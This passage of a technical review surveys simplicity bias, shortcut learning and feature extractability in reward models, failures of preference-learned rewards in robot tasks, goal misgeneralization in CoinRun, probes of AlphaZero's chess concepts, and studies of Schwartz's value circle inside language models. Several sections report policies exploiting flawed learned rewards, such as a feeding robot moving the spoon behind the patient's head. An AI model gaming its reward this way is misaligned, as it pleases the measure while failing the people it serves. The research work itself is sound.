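Networks may have lost little by ignoring features that agreed with the simple one, so the group also made the simple, linear feature less reliable. It could now predict only 95% of labels, while each of several seven-band features could predict 100%. The networks still relied on the linear feature and got about 95% of new examples right. They fitted 98% or more of the training examples, so the problem barely showed in their training accuracy. Standard remedies, such as averaging several networks or training on deliberately altered inputs, did not make the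 networks use the complex features.

Shah and colleagues proved that gradient descent behaves this way in a network with one hidden layer, when the choice is between a linear feature and a three-band one. Suppose the three-band feature is 0 for one class and either −1 or 1, equally often, for the other. Its average is 0 for both classes, so a unit that starts with small random weights gets almost no signal to use it. The linear feature has a different average for each class, so its weight grows at once. Once the linear feature has reduced the loss, little error remains to drive learning of the three-band feature.

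A reward model also learns little from pairs it already ranks correctly by a wide margin, so an easy feature that explains most of the labels could slow the learning of a harder one. These experiments used artificial data and networks trained from scratch, so they show that a network can ignore a better feature, but not how often a pretrained network will. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) later gave a rigorous definition of simplicity bias for networks with one hidden layer.

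### Predictive features and available features

A network can also rely on a feature because it is prominent. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a feature's predictivity (how often it indicates the right label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract and use it). They generated examples from two hidden numbers, called core and shortcut. The sign of the core number indicated the right label 90% of the time, and the sign of the shortcut number did so at most that often.

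The researchers made the shortcut more available by multiplying it by a constant before combining it with the other feature in a 100-number input. This adds no information about the label, so an ideal classifier would not rely on the shortcut any more than before, but the networks did. When the two features were equally predictive, the networks favoured the larger one, and with a large enough multiplier they favoured it even when it was less predictive. With a multiplier of 64 and a shortcut that was right 85% of the time, deeper networks were more biased towards the shortcut than shallow ones. Purely linear networks had relatively little bias, but one hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to create it.

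The effect also appeared in images. Each image contained a circle and a square whose colours predicted the label. When the circle was larger, ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, relied too much on the circle's colour, even if the square's colour predicted the label better. This may help explain why classifiers often use the background of a photograph, which usually covers more area than the object does.

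Hermann and colleagues traced the bias to the neural tangent kernel. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) builds on this by identifying shortcuts with the patterns that have the largest eigenvalues, which a network learns first. In its experiments, a shortcut became more available as its correlation with the true label increased, so predictivity and availability are hard to separate completely in practice. When there were several shortcuts, the measure couldn't detect one that the network learned later than another. Engineers who remove the most obvious shortcut in a reward model may therefore leave others in place.

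### Features that are easy to extract after pretraining

In a pretrained model, a feature's availability depends on how the model already represents it. Researchers often test this with a probe, a small classifier that predicts the feature from the model's internal states. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) point out that accuracy alone is a poor guide, because probes can score similarly on pretrained and randomly initialised networks. They instead measure the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the internal states, which reflects both the probe's accuracy and how much effort it takes to achieve that accuracy.

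Encoding a label takes 1 bit if the probe gives it a probability of 50%, but only about 0.01 bits at 99%. Suppose a probe gives each correct label a probability of 50% until it has learned a feature, and 99% afterwards. If it learns the feature after 50 examples, encoding 1,000 labels takes about 64 bits. If it needs 500 examples, encoding them takes about 507 bits. The final accuracy is the same in both cases, but the feature learned after 50 examples is much easier to extract.

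Description length measured in this way depends on the learner, so a rule that is simple for one learner may be complicated for another. *What they do when in doubt* (2020) reports that when training examples fitted more than one rule, sequence-to-sequence models each tended to follow the rule that had the shorter description for it. Different architectures had very different preferences.

Lovering and colleagues proposed in 2021 that extractability predicts how a pretrained model will generalise after fine-tuning, because the model is more likely to rely on features that are easy to extract, even if those features predict the labels less well. They found support for this in supervised fine-tuning, where a model trains directly on labelled examples.

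Cruz, Pona and colleagues tested the hypothesis with reinforcement learning in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023). They trained GPT-2 to continue film reviews. In one task, each prompt began with a score out of 10, and GPT-2 earned reward for positive text if the score was above 6 and for negative text otherwise. A separate language model, trained to classify sentiment, measured how positive the text was. The target feature was a score above 6, and the shortcut was the word "review" after the score.

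In the basic version, the high score and the word "review" appeared together or not at all, so either feature was enough to earn full reward. The researchers then tested the model on prompts that contained only one of them. Across several pairs of features, the model earned more reward on these prompts when the target was easier to extract than the shortcut.

The group also added training prompts that contained the shortcut without the target, which gave the model evidence against the shortcut. The harder the target was to extract, the more of these prompts the model needed to do well on new ones.

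| Target feature | Share of shortcut-only prompts needed |
|---|---|
| The easiest to extract | 0% |
| "Film" or "movie" | 1% |
| Score above 6 | 5% |
| Number of spaces | 50% |

A model could pass that test without learning the target. Results were mixed on prompts that contained the target but not the shortcut, a combination that never appeared in training. In the task with spaces, the model seems to have learned to write negative text whatever the prompt. When half the training prompts contain only the shortcut, a quarter contain the target, so negative text is correct three times out of four.

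This experiment tested the policy's generalisation, not the reward model's. The researchers' code checked for the target and set the direction of the reward accordingly, so the policy could learn the wrong feature even though the reward used the right one. Lovering and colleagues' supervised results are more relevant to reward models, because reward models also learn directly from labelled data, in the form of comparisons. Cruz and colleagues also used models that are small by today's standards, considered one shortcut at a time, and discarded runs in which the policy failed on prompts with neither feature.

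### "A good answer" against "a long answer"

Suppose people comparing two answers usually prefer the better one, which is usually also longer. A reward model trained on their choices could learn to score either quality or length.

A program written from scratch to measure length would be far shorter than one that recognised good answers, because it would only have to count words, while the other would need a great deal of knowledge about the world and about people. After pretraining, the network already contains much of that knowledge, so the gap could be far smaller. Suppose quality takes 1,000 bits more to describe than length, and that quality predicts 80% of the labels while length predicts 65%. A learner that minimised total description length would switch from length to quality after about 4,700 comparisons. But the networks in the experiments by Shah and colleagues kept using the less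 accurate feature even when they had enough data to learn the better one, so a real reward model might not switch.

Whether length or quality is the more sensitive feature depends on which changes to an answer count as small. Replacing "take two tablets" with "take twenty tablets" barely affects an answer's length but could make it dangerous, so quality is more sensitive to that change. Adding three sentences of padding changes the length a lot and the quality hardly at all. Quality might therefore be the smoother of the two for a network whose features represent meaning.

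Weight norm favours whichever feature has the larger scale in the base model's internal states. For example, long and short answers might differ by 10 units on one internal feature, while good and bad answers differ by 1 unit on another. To produce a score gap of 2, the final layer needs a weight of 0.2 on length or 2 on quality. Weight decay penalises the square of each weight, so the penalty for using quality is 100 times as large. Hermann and colleagues gave their shortcut the same advantage by scaling it up.

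Nobody has shown which of the two takes up more of the weight space around the pretrained weights, and experiments with random weights don't measure this.

Of these kinds of simplicity, extractability is the most likely to favour quality. Base models train on huge amounts of text in which people praise, criticise and correct what others have written, so they may represent quality in a form that a linear layer can extract, but they may represent length just as clearly. Before training a reward model, engineers could measure how easily each feature can be extracted by applying the method of Voita and Titov to the base model, with one set of labels for quality and another for length. To separate the two features, they would need examples in which good answers were short as often as long. If length turned out to be much easier to extract, the results of Cruz and colleagues suggest adding comparisons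 in which the longer answer is worse.

*A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* recommends suspicion of simple solutions to hard problems, because they probably depend on shortcuts. The paper uses a small network to detect shortcuts in a dataset. For human comparisons, a small network given only word counts and formatting could show how many of the labels a reward model might predict without representing quality. This check would miss subtler shortcuts, such as agreement with the rater's opinions, because a small network could not detect agreement from those features. A large pretrained model might detect it as easily as quality.

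## Rewards and value functions learned from scratch in control tasks and games

A network that starts from random weights has no pretrained concepts, so whatever it learns must come from its training signal and its own biases. Researchers have studied such networks mainly in simulated robotics, video games and chess. They usually know the true reward in simulated tasks, so they can compare the learned reward with it. Most of the studies date from 2020 to 2024 and used small networks.

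### Accurate rewards that train bad policies

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He et al., 2022) studies reward models under nearly ideal conditions. In the Reacher task, a two-jointed arm must move its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a patient's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on the patient's arm.

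For each task, the group took an expert policy and replaced between 0% and 100% of its actions with random ones. This gave 324 trajectories, which form 52,326 pairs. The group used the true reward function to rank the two trajectories in each pair, so the labels contained no errors. A network with two hidden layers learned a reward from these labels, and the group trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true one.

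| Task | Accuracy on held-out pairs | Policy trained on | Learned reward | True reward | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 97% | True reward | 3.4 | −5.6 | 83% |
| | | Learned reward | 45.0 | −42.7 | 10% |
| Feeding | 98% | True reward | 124.0 | 128.9 | 99% |
| | | Learned reward | 277.2 | −27.4 | 60% |
| Itch Scratching | 93% | True reward | 10.3 | 248.4 | 97% |
| | | Learned reward | 16.6 | −47.2 | 1% |

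In every task, the learned reward is higher for the bad policy than for the good one, so the bad results come from errors in the learned reward, not from a failure to optimise it. These errors could not show up on the held-out pairs, because those pairs came from the same mixture of expert and random actions as the training pairs.

In Reacher, the arm folded up and spun as fast as it could. Speed had a slight positive correlation with reward in the labelled trajectories, and the network had learned a small positive weight on it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each unit of speed adds 0.1 to the score. If the labelled speeds never exceed 5, speed adds at most 0.5 and rarely changes which trajectory ranks higher, but it adds 10 for an arm spinning at a speed of 100.

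In Feeding, the reward model learned the signed difference between spoon and mouth instead of the distance. The table shows a simplified version.

| Spoon position | Signed difference (cm) | True reward (minus the distance) | Learned reward (signed difference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 cm in front of the mouth | −30 | −30 | −30 |
| 10 cm in front | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| At the mouth | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 cm behind | 20 | −20 | 20 |

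The trained robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head. Nearly all the labelled trajectories approached the patient from the front, where the learned and true rewards are the same. The learned reward is also simpler, because it is a straight line and the true reward bends at the mouth.

Increasing the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326 raised the success rate from 6% to 60% in Feeding but only from 4% to 10% in Reacher. In Itch Scratching, the success rate never exceeded about 1%.

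### Distractors, labelling errors and missing information

Reacher's true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the effort used. The reward model also received the joint angles, their speeds and the target's coordinates, which Tien and colleagues call distractor features. Removing all of them greatly improved the trained policy, and performance fell almost in proportion to the number left in. Removing distractors didn't help in Feeding, where the misleading feature was the spoon's position relative to the mouth. The true reward also uses that feature, so a robot trained without the irrelevant inputs would still have reached behind the patient's head.

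The group then simulated four kinds of imperfect labeller. The first made random errors, mostly on close pairs, and the second gave slightly less weight to the earlier parts of each trajectory. The third skipped pairs in which both trajectories were bad, and the fourth reversed 10% of its labels. These imperfections greatly reduced the true return of the trained policies, but accuracy on held-out pairs stayed high. With the first and third labellers, accuracy was at least as high as with perfect labels. Some reward models with 99.5% accuracy produced worse policies than models with 98.5% accuracy that were trained on less data.

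The first labeller got fewer than 3% of the pairs wrong, but these errors still harmed the policies, even though the group stopped training early. Spectral bias might suggest that a network would largely ignore such errors if stopped early. Adding more comparisons from this labeller also seemed to make the policies worse, although the error rate stayed about the same.

To see where the learned rewards went wrong, the study used EPIC, which measures the distance between two reward functions while ignoring differences in scale and potential shaping. In Feeding, the reward learned from noisy labels was closer to the true reward than the one learned from perfect labels on the labelled behaviour (0.136 against 0.165), but further from it on the behaviour that policies produced during training (0.164 against 0.130). The gaps are small and averaged over only three runs, but larger reward networks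 showed the same pattern, matching the true reward better than smaller ones on labelled behaviour and worse on behaviour the policies produced.

Hiding information from the reward model caused the most obvious failure. In a separate Feeding experiment, a policy succeeded 97% of the time when its reward model could observe everything the true reward depended on, but only 4% of the time when the reward model could not observe the food, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled what was on it. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food, so the policy could do the task without this information if its reward was right, but the reward model needed it to learn that reward.

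The Itch Scratching task most directly tests whether a network can build a human concept from simpler parts. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the right spot, moves a minimum distance from its last point of contact, and presses no harder than a set limit. The reward model received all of these quantities as inputs but still failed, even with more data, a larger network, perfect labels or no distractors. When Tien and colleagues added an input that indicated whether the robot had just scratched, performance improved drastically. The network could learn from the labels to reward scratching once it had this input, but it had not learned from them to recognise scratching on its own. Pretraining might supply a similar feature for "honest" or "fair", and the argument that training could find human values by default depends on this.

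Two possible remedies did not work. The group first penalised the policy for behaviour that a second network scored as unlike the labelled data. The policy exploited this network's errors too, and the results got worse. The group then kept labelling new behaviour as the policy learned, as Christiano and colleagues had recommended. After 50 rounds with ten new trajectories each, accuracy was still high but the policy was still poor. The group calls this test preliminary, and ten trajectories per round may have been too few.

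### The same data, different rewards

In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) built six small grid-world tasks to study this failure in offline data, which engineers collect once, before any policy trains on the reward. In three of the tasks, the agent carries a glass of water, which ripples when the agent moves and settles when the agent stops. If an agent walks straight to the goal and stops there, still water predicts success. A reward model could therefore learn to reward still water, and a policy could then earn that reward by stopping anywhere.

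In the other tasks, the goal has a typical position or colour in 90% of the training environments. Chen and colleagues limited bad trajectories to 10% of the data to imitate settings where failures are expensive. These trajectories are the ones that would show still water without success.

The standard method often worked, but in a test with 25 random seeds, 6 runs failed completely and ended with a poor policy. The paper attributes most of the difference in average results to how often the reward model learned the misleading feature, so the outcome depended partly on chance. Some runs still failed with 900 comparisons, triple the original budget. With 1,500, the results were about as consistent as those of the researchers' own method, which chooses informative trajectories and sorts them into a ranking. That method failed in 2 of 25 runs, but the difference from 6 is only weak evidence that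 it fails less often (p = 0.08).

### Training a new policy on a finished reward

A policy trained alongside a reward model may behave well even if the final reward is bad, because the policy may no longer be clumsy by the time the reward model loses the ability to score clumsy behaviour. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues tested for this in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) by freezing the learned reward and using it to train a new policy from random weights.

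They used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot whose true reward is little more than forward speed minus a penalty for effort. Software generated the labels from the true reward with the Bradley–Terry formula, so each reward model learned from 2,000 comparisons with few or no errors. They varied the original policy's total training from 1 million to 8 million steps by changing how long it trained between rounds of labelling. With longer training, the original policy did better on the true reward, but new policies trained on the frozen reward model did worse.

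McKinney and colleagues suggest that a well-trained policy mostly supplies examples of good running. The reward model then learns to tell good running from slightly better running, but gets few labels on the stages between falling over and running, which a new policy has to learn first. Tien and colleagues had less trouble with the same robot, and their learned rewards roughly agreed with the true one when they used 7,140 or more comparisons. They deliberately included behaviour ranging from random to expert in their data, which may explain the better result, although the two experiments also differ in other ways.

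A second experiment tests how reward models score states for which they have no labels. An agent in a grid world earns reward for staying in an inner room. The original policy rarely leaves that room, so the reward model has little data on the outer room. Some of the networks gave falsely high scores to squares there, which McKinney and colleagues call reward delusions. Policies trained on a single frozen reward network varied widely, and many earned almost nothing. Policies trained on the average of five networks all did at least as well as the original policy. The networks made different mistakes in the outer room, so averaging reduced the highest false scores. Averaging would not remove a mistake that all five networks shared, such as rewarding a spoon for passing the mouth.

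*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) corrects a flawed reward instead of learning one from scratch. New policies trained on the corrected rewards performed almost optimally in simulations of traffic control, blood-glucose monitoring and a pandemic. In the glucose task, however, performance deteriorated when the new policy trained for many more steps than the researchers had used during the repair. They recommend training new policies for the same number of steps as in the repair, which suggests that the corrected reward was accurate only for policies trained to about that level.

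### What CoinRun value functions respond to

Value functions trained on outcomes avoid human error because the game supplies the reward. In CoinRun, a player runs and jumps past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward. A value function for this game estimates the chance of reaching the coin, discounted for delay.

Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (*Understanding RL Vision*, 2020) examined a network that produced both the value estimate and the policy. They used a method called attribution to trace the value estimate back to features in the hidden layers. The third of five convolutional layers contained features that detected coins, enemies, walls and buzzsaws. Coins usually raised the value estimate and enemies lowered it. The estimate once jumped from 95% to 98% for a single frame because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background had activated the coin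 feature.

To check that the agent used these features, the researchers removed some of them. If $z$ is the internal state at one position and $v$ is the direction that represents buzzsaws, the edited state is

$$z' = z - \frac{v\cdot z}{v\cdot v}\,v$$

For example, removing the direction (1, 0) from the state (3, 4) leaves (0, 4). After the researchers edited the network this way, the agent failed because of buzzsaws in 12.8% of levels, up from 0.4%, and its other failures hardly changed. When they made the buzzsaws invisible to the original network, it failed because of them in 32.2% of levels, so the network must have had other ways to detect buzzsaws that the analysis had missed.

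Hilton and colleagues suspected that these recognisable features arose because the game generates a new layout for every level. Their diversity hypothesis is that a network usually develops interpretable features for some aspect of the data, such as the objects in a game, if its training examples vary enough in that aspect, but not otherwise. They tested this by training networks on different numbers of levels and having two researchers judge whether each feature made sense. The table shows the average of two networks for each number of levels.

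| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

All the networks completed more than 99% of their training levels. A network trained on only 100 levels seemed to have memorised how many steps remained in each, and it used irrelevant background objects to tell them apart. Judgements of which features were interpretable were subjective. For one of the 100-level networks, one researcher called 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. The researchers could also sometimes guess how many levels a network had trained on. Hilton and colleagues call the hypothesis "highly unproven".

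If the coin and the wall are both always at the end of the level, even 100,000 layouts don't show which one is rewarded. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents with the coin always at the right-hand end, then placed it elsewhere. The agents usually ran past it. The researchers also compared the critic's value estimates on 950 images from different parts of a level, with and without a coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. Hilton and colleagues had found that coins did raise the value, but in a different network and a slightly different version of the game.

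The policy and the critic learned different substitutes for the coin. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the critic's value was highest just before the wall, but the policy went through the wall all 114 times it got there. The critic's output seems to have depended on the wall, whereas the policy just moved right. A correct value function would therefore not guarantee a correct policy, even though the policy learns from it.

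An agent's success rate can hide this kind of failure. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the standard way collected the moved coin in 59% of levels. An agent that ignores the coin would still run into it in about 55.5%, and the researchers think the small difference could come from better skill at avoiding hazards.

Langosco and colleagues greatly improved the agents' behaviour by placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents learned to seek the coin anywhere when its position varied only within the last fifth of the level during training. But in a maze task, agents trained to find cheese near the top right corner continued to rely on its usual location until the researchers spread it over quite a large area.

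When nothing in the data separates two features, which one the network learns to follow depends on its biases. In another maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time. Whether this counts as a mistake depends on whether the intended goal was the line or the colour yellow.

### What a linear probe can show

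The chess studies ask a different question, which is whether a network's internal states contain human concepts at all. The usual tool is a linear probe, whose prediction is a weighted sum of the values in the internal state $z$:

$$\hat{c} = w\cdot z + b$$

Researchers fit the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ on examples where they know the right answer, then test the probe's predictions on new ones. The network doesn't change. If those predictions are accurate, the state contains information about the concept in a form that a very simple model can use.

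A probe's success on a hidden layer shows that the network has computed something useful only if the probe does better there than on the raw input. Each layer only transforms what it receives, so it can make information easier to extract but cannot add information that the input lacks. For example, if the input lists the pieces on a chessboard, material (the total strength of each side's pieces) is already a weighted sum of that input, with a queen counting as 9 points and a pawn as 1. A probe for material would therefore work without any network.

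A probe can detect a concept that the network doesn't use. Suppose a critic's internal state consists of two numbers, one for whether a coin is visible and one for whether the wall is, and its output is 10 times the second. A probe would detect the coin perfectly, but changing the first number would never affect the output. To show that the output depends on a feature, researchers have to change the feature, as Hilton and colleagues did with buzzsaws.

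A failed probe does not show that a concept is absent, because the network might represent it in a way that no weighted sum can detect. A probe can also only test for concepts that people have already defined, because someone has to supply the answers used to train it.

### Human concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself from random weights, without any human games. Its network predicts the result and suggests moves, and a search procedure uses both to look ahead. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, probed 20 layers of the network at many points during training.

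They took most of their more complex concepts from the evaluation function of Stockfish 8, a chess engine whose programmers had written formulas for features such as king safety and mobility, and added 116 simpler ones, such as forks and pins. They trained the probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games. They also fitted probes to random numbers, to check that a layer with 16,384 values could not predict arbitrary targets.

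The probes predicted many concepts more accurately from AlphaZero's internal layers than from the board. Many of these concepts emerged at about the same point early in training, when the network's choice of moves was also changing rapidly. A second training run produced a very similar pattern, so the result did not depend on one particular set of starting weights.

McGrath and colleagues also predicted AlphaZero's value estimates from the human concepts. Material was the main predictor early in training, and king safety and mobility became important only relatively late. This order makes sense, because a large advantage in material decides many games between weak players, while an exposed king matters most against an opponent who can attack it. It also fits the tendency of networks to learn simple features first. The weights in this analysis show only correlations, and McGrath and colleagues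 say that their probing method can't establish causes.

The probes could not fully reconstruct many human concepts, and the positions with the largest errors had features in common, so the errors were not just random. AlphaZero's preferred openings also developed in a different order from those of human players over the centuries. All the test positions came from human games, so the results show agreement only on the kinds of positions that people reach, which is closer to the familiar-case test than to the changed-case test.

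### Concepts that were new to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero had and people lacked. They started from positions where two late versions of the program disagreed about the best move. In each one, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search chose with lines that it rejected. They then looked for a direction $v$ in the network's internal states such that, at each step,

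$$v\cdot z_{\text{chosen}} \ge v\cdot z_{\text{rejected}}$$

The method favours directions with few nonzero entries, and it reverses the inequality for plans that avoid something. It needs no human labels, because the search supplies examples of better and worse play to compare.

The group tested whether each direction represented something useful by training an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that exemplified it, then checking whether that version's moves improved in new positions of the same kind. They also required that the earlier version had not already known the concept. These two requirements removed 97.6% of the directions. A novelty test removed 27.1% of the rest, keeping a direction only if it could be reconstructed better from the internal states from AlphaZero's own games than from those from human games.

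The group then had four top grandmasters study examples of AlphaZero's moves, and all four got better at finding the program's choices in new positions that used the same concepts. In one example, most players would continue an attack by capturing with a rook, but AlphaZero retreats its queen to regroup on the other side of the board. Schut and colleagues observe that the new concepts often combine familiar ideas in ways that break the principles human players usually follow.

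The study tested only four players, and its before-and-after comparison can't rule out the effect of practice. The novelty test compares AlphaZero with games people have played, so it could count an idea as new when players understand it but rarely use it. Still, the study gives some evidence that a network trained on outcomes can acquire useful concepts that experts don't have. Such a network need not organise its knowledge as people do, even where that knowledge overlaps with theirs.

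### Why chess concepts are weak evidence about moral ones

AlphaZero supports part of the natural abstraction argument. It learned chess without human data, yet it acquired many concepts that people had also found useful in the game. But the rules make material important whether or not people have a word for it. A player with an extra queen usually wins, so any network that predicts results well has to keep track of queens.

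AlphaZero learned chess from the results of games, which are decided by the rules, so it had no human raters to model. But when two people disagree about whether a pay cut is fair, no later event has to prove one of them right. A network that learns fairness from labels is learning from people's judgements, and it can predict those by modelling the people.

In chess, the match also seems to be closer when the rules define the concept more directly. Schut and colleagues used labelled examples to look for directions in AlphaZero's network that represented known human concepts. On new positions, the directions for individual pieces ranked examples correctly 99% of the time, compared with 76% for Stockfish's evaluation terms. Part of the gap may come from arbitrary choices that programmers made in Stockfish's formulas, and definitions of fairness or harm contain many more such choices.

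A probe for fairness would also be harder to check than a probe for material in chess. Stockfish can calculate material for any position, including one that no person has seen. For fairness, researchers have only people's answers, so a successful probe might have found either fairness or what people would call fair.

The amount of feedback differs too. AlphaZero's training sampled about 4 billion positions, many of them more than once, each labelled with the game's result. Tien and colleagues trained their reward models on at most 52,326 comparisons, and the models failed to learn what scratching was.

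A network trained to predict a world with people in it may well learn the concepts that human values depend on, such as promises and injuries, much as AlphaZero learned what a queen is worth. AlphaZero also learned from the results of games how to weigh one advantage against another, such as a pawn against a safer king. But when someone can keep a promise only by causing an injury, the network needs labels to learn how to weigh one against the other.

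## Whether pretrained models represent values as people do

AlphaZero learned what a queen is worth because the rules of chess make queens useful. A language model trains on text in which people praise, blame and argue with each other, so it might learn how human values relate to one another before anyone trains it on a reward. Researchers can check this with the structure test, which compares the relations between values inside a model with those in people. Several recent studies take the human pattern from a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz.

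### Schwartz's circle

Schwartz's 1992 theory arranges basic values in a circle according to the goals behind them. Neighbouring values have compatible goals, and values on opposite sides conflict. "Benevolence: caring", devotion to the welfare of people close to you, is next to "universalism: concern", a commitment to equality and justice for everyone, and many actions serve both. "Self-direction: action", the freedom to decide what you do, is opposite "conformity: rules", because people who follow every rule give up some of that freedom.

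A later version of the theory has 19 values. In *Steering Geometry*, Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) use a version with 20, which language researchers made by adding objectivity. Twenty evenly spaced values are 18° apart, so the predicted similarity between values $b$ and $b'$, numbered in order round the circle, is

$$T_{bb'} = \cos\big(\min(|b-b'|,\ 20-|b-b'|)\times 18^\circ\big)$$

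The minimum picks the shorter way round, which makes values 1 and 20 neighbours.

| Pair of values | Steps apart | Angle | Predicted similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence: caring and universalism: concern | 1 | 18° | 0.95 |
| Self-direction: action and power: resources | 5 | 90° | 0 |
| Self-direction: action and conformity: rules | 10 | 180° | −1 |

### From internal states to a matrix of similarities

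Abootorabi and colleagues assembled 26,428 examples. Each has a question, an answer that expresses one of the 20 values, and an answer that is neutral about that value. Nearly all the examples come from a collection of 9,324 arguments that crowdworkers had labelled with the values each argument expresses, and a language model wrote the neutral answers. The researchers used 200 examples for each value.

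The simplest of their methods finds a direction for each value by averaging:

$$v_b = \text{average of } \big[a(q, c^+) - a(q, c^-)\big]$$

Here $a$ is the model's internal state at a chosen layer, $q$ is the question, $c^+$ is the answer that expresses the value and $c^-$ is the neutral answer. In steering, researchers add $v_b$ to the internal state while the model answers a new question, which makes the model more likely to choose the answer that expresses the value.

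The group subtracted the average of all 20 directions from each one, since anything the directions all shared would make every pair look similar. They then calculated the cosine of the angle between each pair of directions, which gives 190 similarities to compare with the predicted ones. Their main measure is the rank correlation, which is 1 if the pairs come in the predicted order of similarity and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

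The table shows the results for Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B before and after instruction tuning, which trains a base model to follow requests. The last column shows the increase from steering in the share of questions on which the base model chose the answer that expressed the value.

| Source of the directions | Rank correlation, base model | Rank correlation, instruction-tuned | Steering gain, base model (percentage points) |
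|---|---|---|---|
| Raw internal states | 0.22 | 0.13 | – |
| *Differences between internal states* | | | |
| SAS (averages features from a second network) | 0.51 | 0.33 | 10.0 |
| CAA (the simple average above) | 0.46 | 0.24 | 11.7 |
| SphericalSteer (rotates the state) | 0.40 | 0.20 | 9.4 |
| ODESteer (moves the state along a curve) | 0.27 | 0.21 | 9.7 |
| *Optimised to change the output* | | | |
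| BiPO | 0.12 | −0.01 | 8.9 |
| OPT | 0.11 | 0.06 | 9.6 |
| COLD-Steer | 0.03 | −0.06 | 5.5 |

The raw states are averages over the answers that express each value, with no neutral answers subtracted. They probably match the circle less well because they also contain each question's topic, which the subtraction removes.

The base model therefore has some of the circle's structure before any reward training, and instruction tuning weakens that structure with every method. Larger models have more of it. With the simple average, the correlation rises from 0.25 in the smallest Qwen3.5 model tested (0.8 billion weights) to 0.46 in the 9-billion-weight model. But a stronger model doesn't always match the circle better. Gemma-4-31B, one of the strongest open models in the study, scores 0.38, while a Qwen model about an eighth of its size scores 0.41.

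Training on labelled values can also produce this kind of structure, so results from base models matter here. *Context-Value-Action Architecture for Value-Driven Large Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a network trained to check whether behaviour fits given values. Its internal representations of the values followed the order of the circle with a score of 0.75 out of 1, though the network may have confused achievement with self-direction.

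### Why optimised directions miss the structure

The OPT method adjusts a direction by gradient descent until the model gives a high probability to the answer that expresses the value and a low one to the neutral answer. Any direction that achieves this is a solution, even if the model doesn't use it to represent the value. The simple average is more constrained, because it is computed from the states the model produces when it reads the two answers.

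One part of the internal state might track whether an answer is caring, and another how well the answer fits the question. Gradient descent could then make the caring answer more probable by exaggerating how well it fits, and could do the same for the other 19 values. Subtracting the average direction would remove this shared effect and leave mostly noise. This would explain correlations near zero, although Abootorabi and colleagues do not test it.

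On Qwen, the optimised directions changed the chosen answers nearly as much as those from the other methods did, so weak steering doesn't explain their lack of structure. The evidence from a second model, Llama 3.1-8B, is less clear, because the optimised directions gained only 6 to 8 points there, while three of the four other methods gained 18 to 20.

The group also steered each model towards one value and tested it on the other 19. Steering with directions from differences between states tended to promote neighbouring values and suppress opposite ones, but optimised directions showed little of this pattern. Across 14 combinations of method and model, how closely a set of directions matched the circle correlated at 0.84 with how closely its side effects followed the circle. The steering gain alone correlated at 0.78, so on this measure the circle adds little to what could be predicted from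 the strength of the steering. The gap between the two correlations was larger on a second measure, which considers only the order of the effects.

### What a correlation of 0.5 leaves unexplained

The ordinary correlation for the best method is also 0.51, so the circle accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the model's similarities. For two randomly chosen pairs of values, the model's similarities match the order the theory predicts about two times in three, compared with one in two by chance.

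Some of the rest could come from random noise in the examples, and some from real differences between the model and people. Schwartz's circle fits people's questionnaire answers only approximately, so nobody should expect a correlation of 1. Running the same comparison on human answers would show what a good score is.

The reported probability of getting 0.51 by chance is below one in ten trillion, but this calculation wrongly treats the 190 pairs as independent, even though each value appears in 19 of them.

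Overlapping examples are a bigger concern. Crowdworkers often assigned several values to one argument, so the 9,324 arguments supplied 25,517 examples, or nearly three each. If caring and concern shared half their examples and the rest had nothing in common, the average directions for the two values would have a cosine of about 0.5 even in a model that represented neither value. Some of the circle might therefore come from the crowdworkers' labels.

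Abootorabi and colleagues checked this by choosing single-label examples where they could, which raised the share of these to about half. The best method's correlation fell from 0.51 to 0.31. The score for raw internal states also fell, from 0.22 to 0.12, so they note that the change of examples may be partly responsible. But overlap would have inflated the raw score too. The correlation fell less with new examples (to 0.45) and paraphrased ones (to 0.44), so the result doesn't depend much on exact wording.

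### Studies of what models answer

Other researchers have compared models with people by giving the models psychological questionnaires. In *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested two small instruction-tuned models, Gemma-2B and Llama3-8B. They told each model to play 125 people, and also amplified features in its internal state. The models' scores on 17 values varied with these changes.

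An algorithm turned the variation into a causal graph, where an arrow from one value to another means that changing the first should also change the second. The researchers compared this graph with a reference graph that OpenAI's GPT-4o drew from Schwartz's theory. Then, using new roles and questions, they changed a value and counted how often other values changed.

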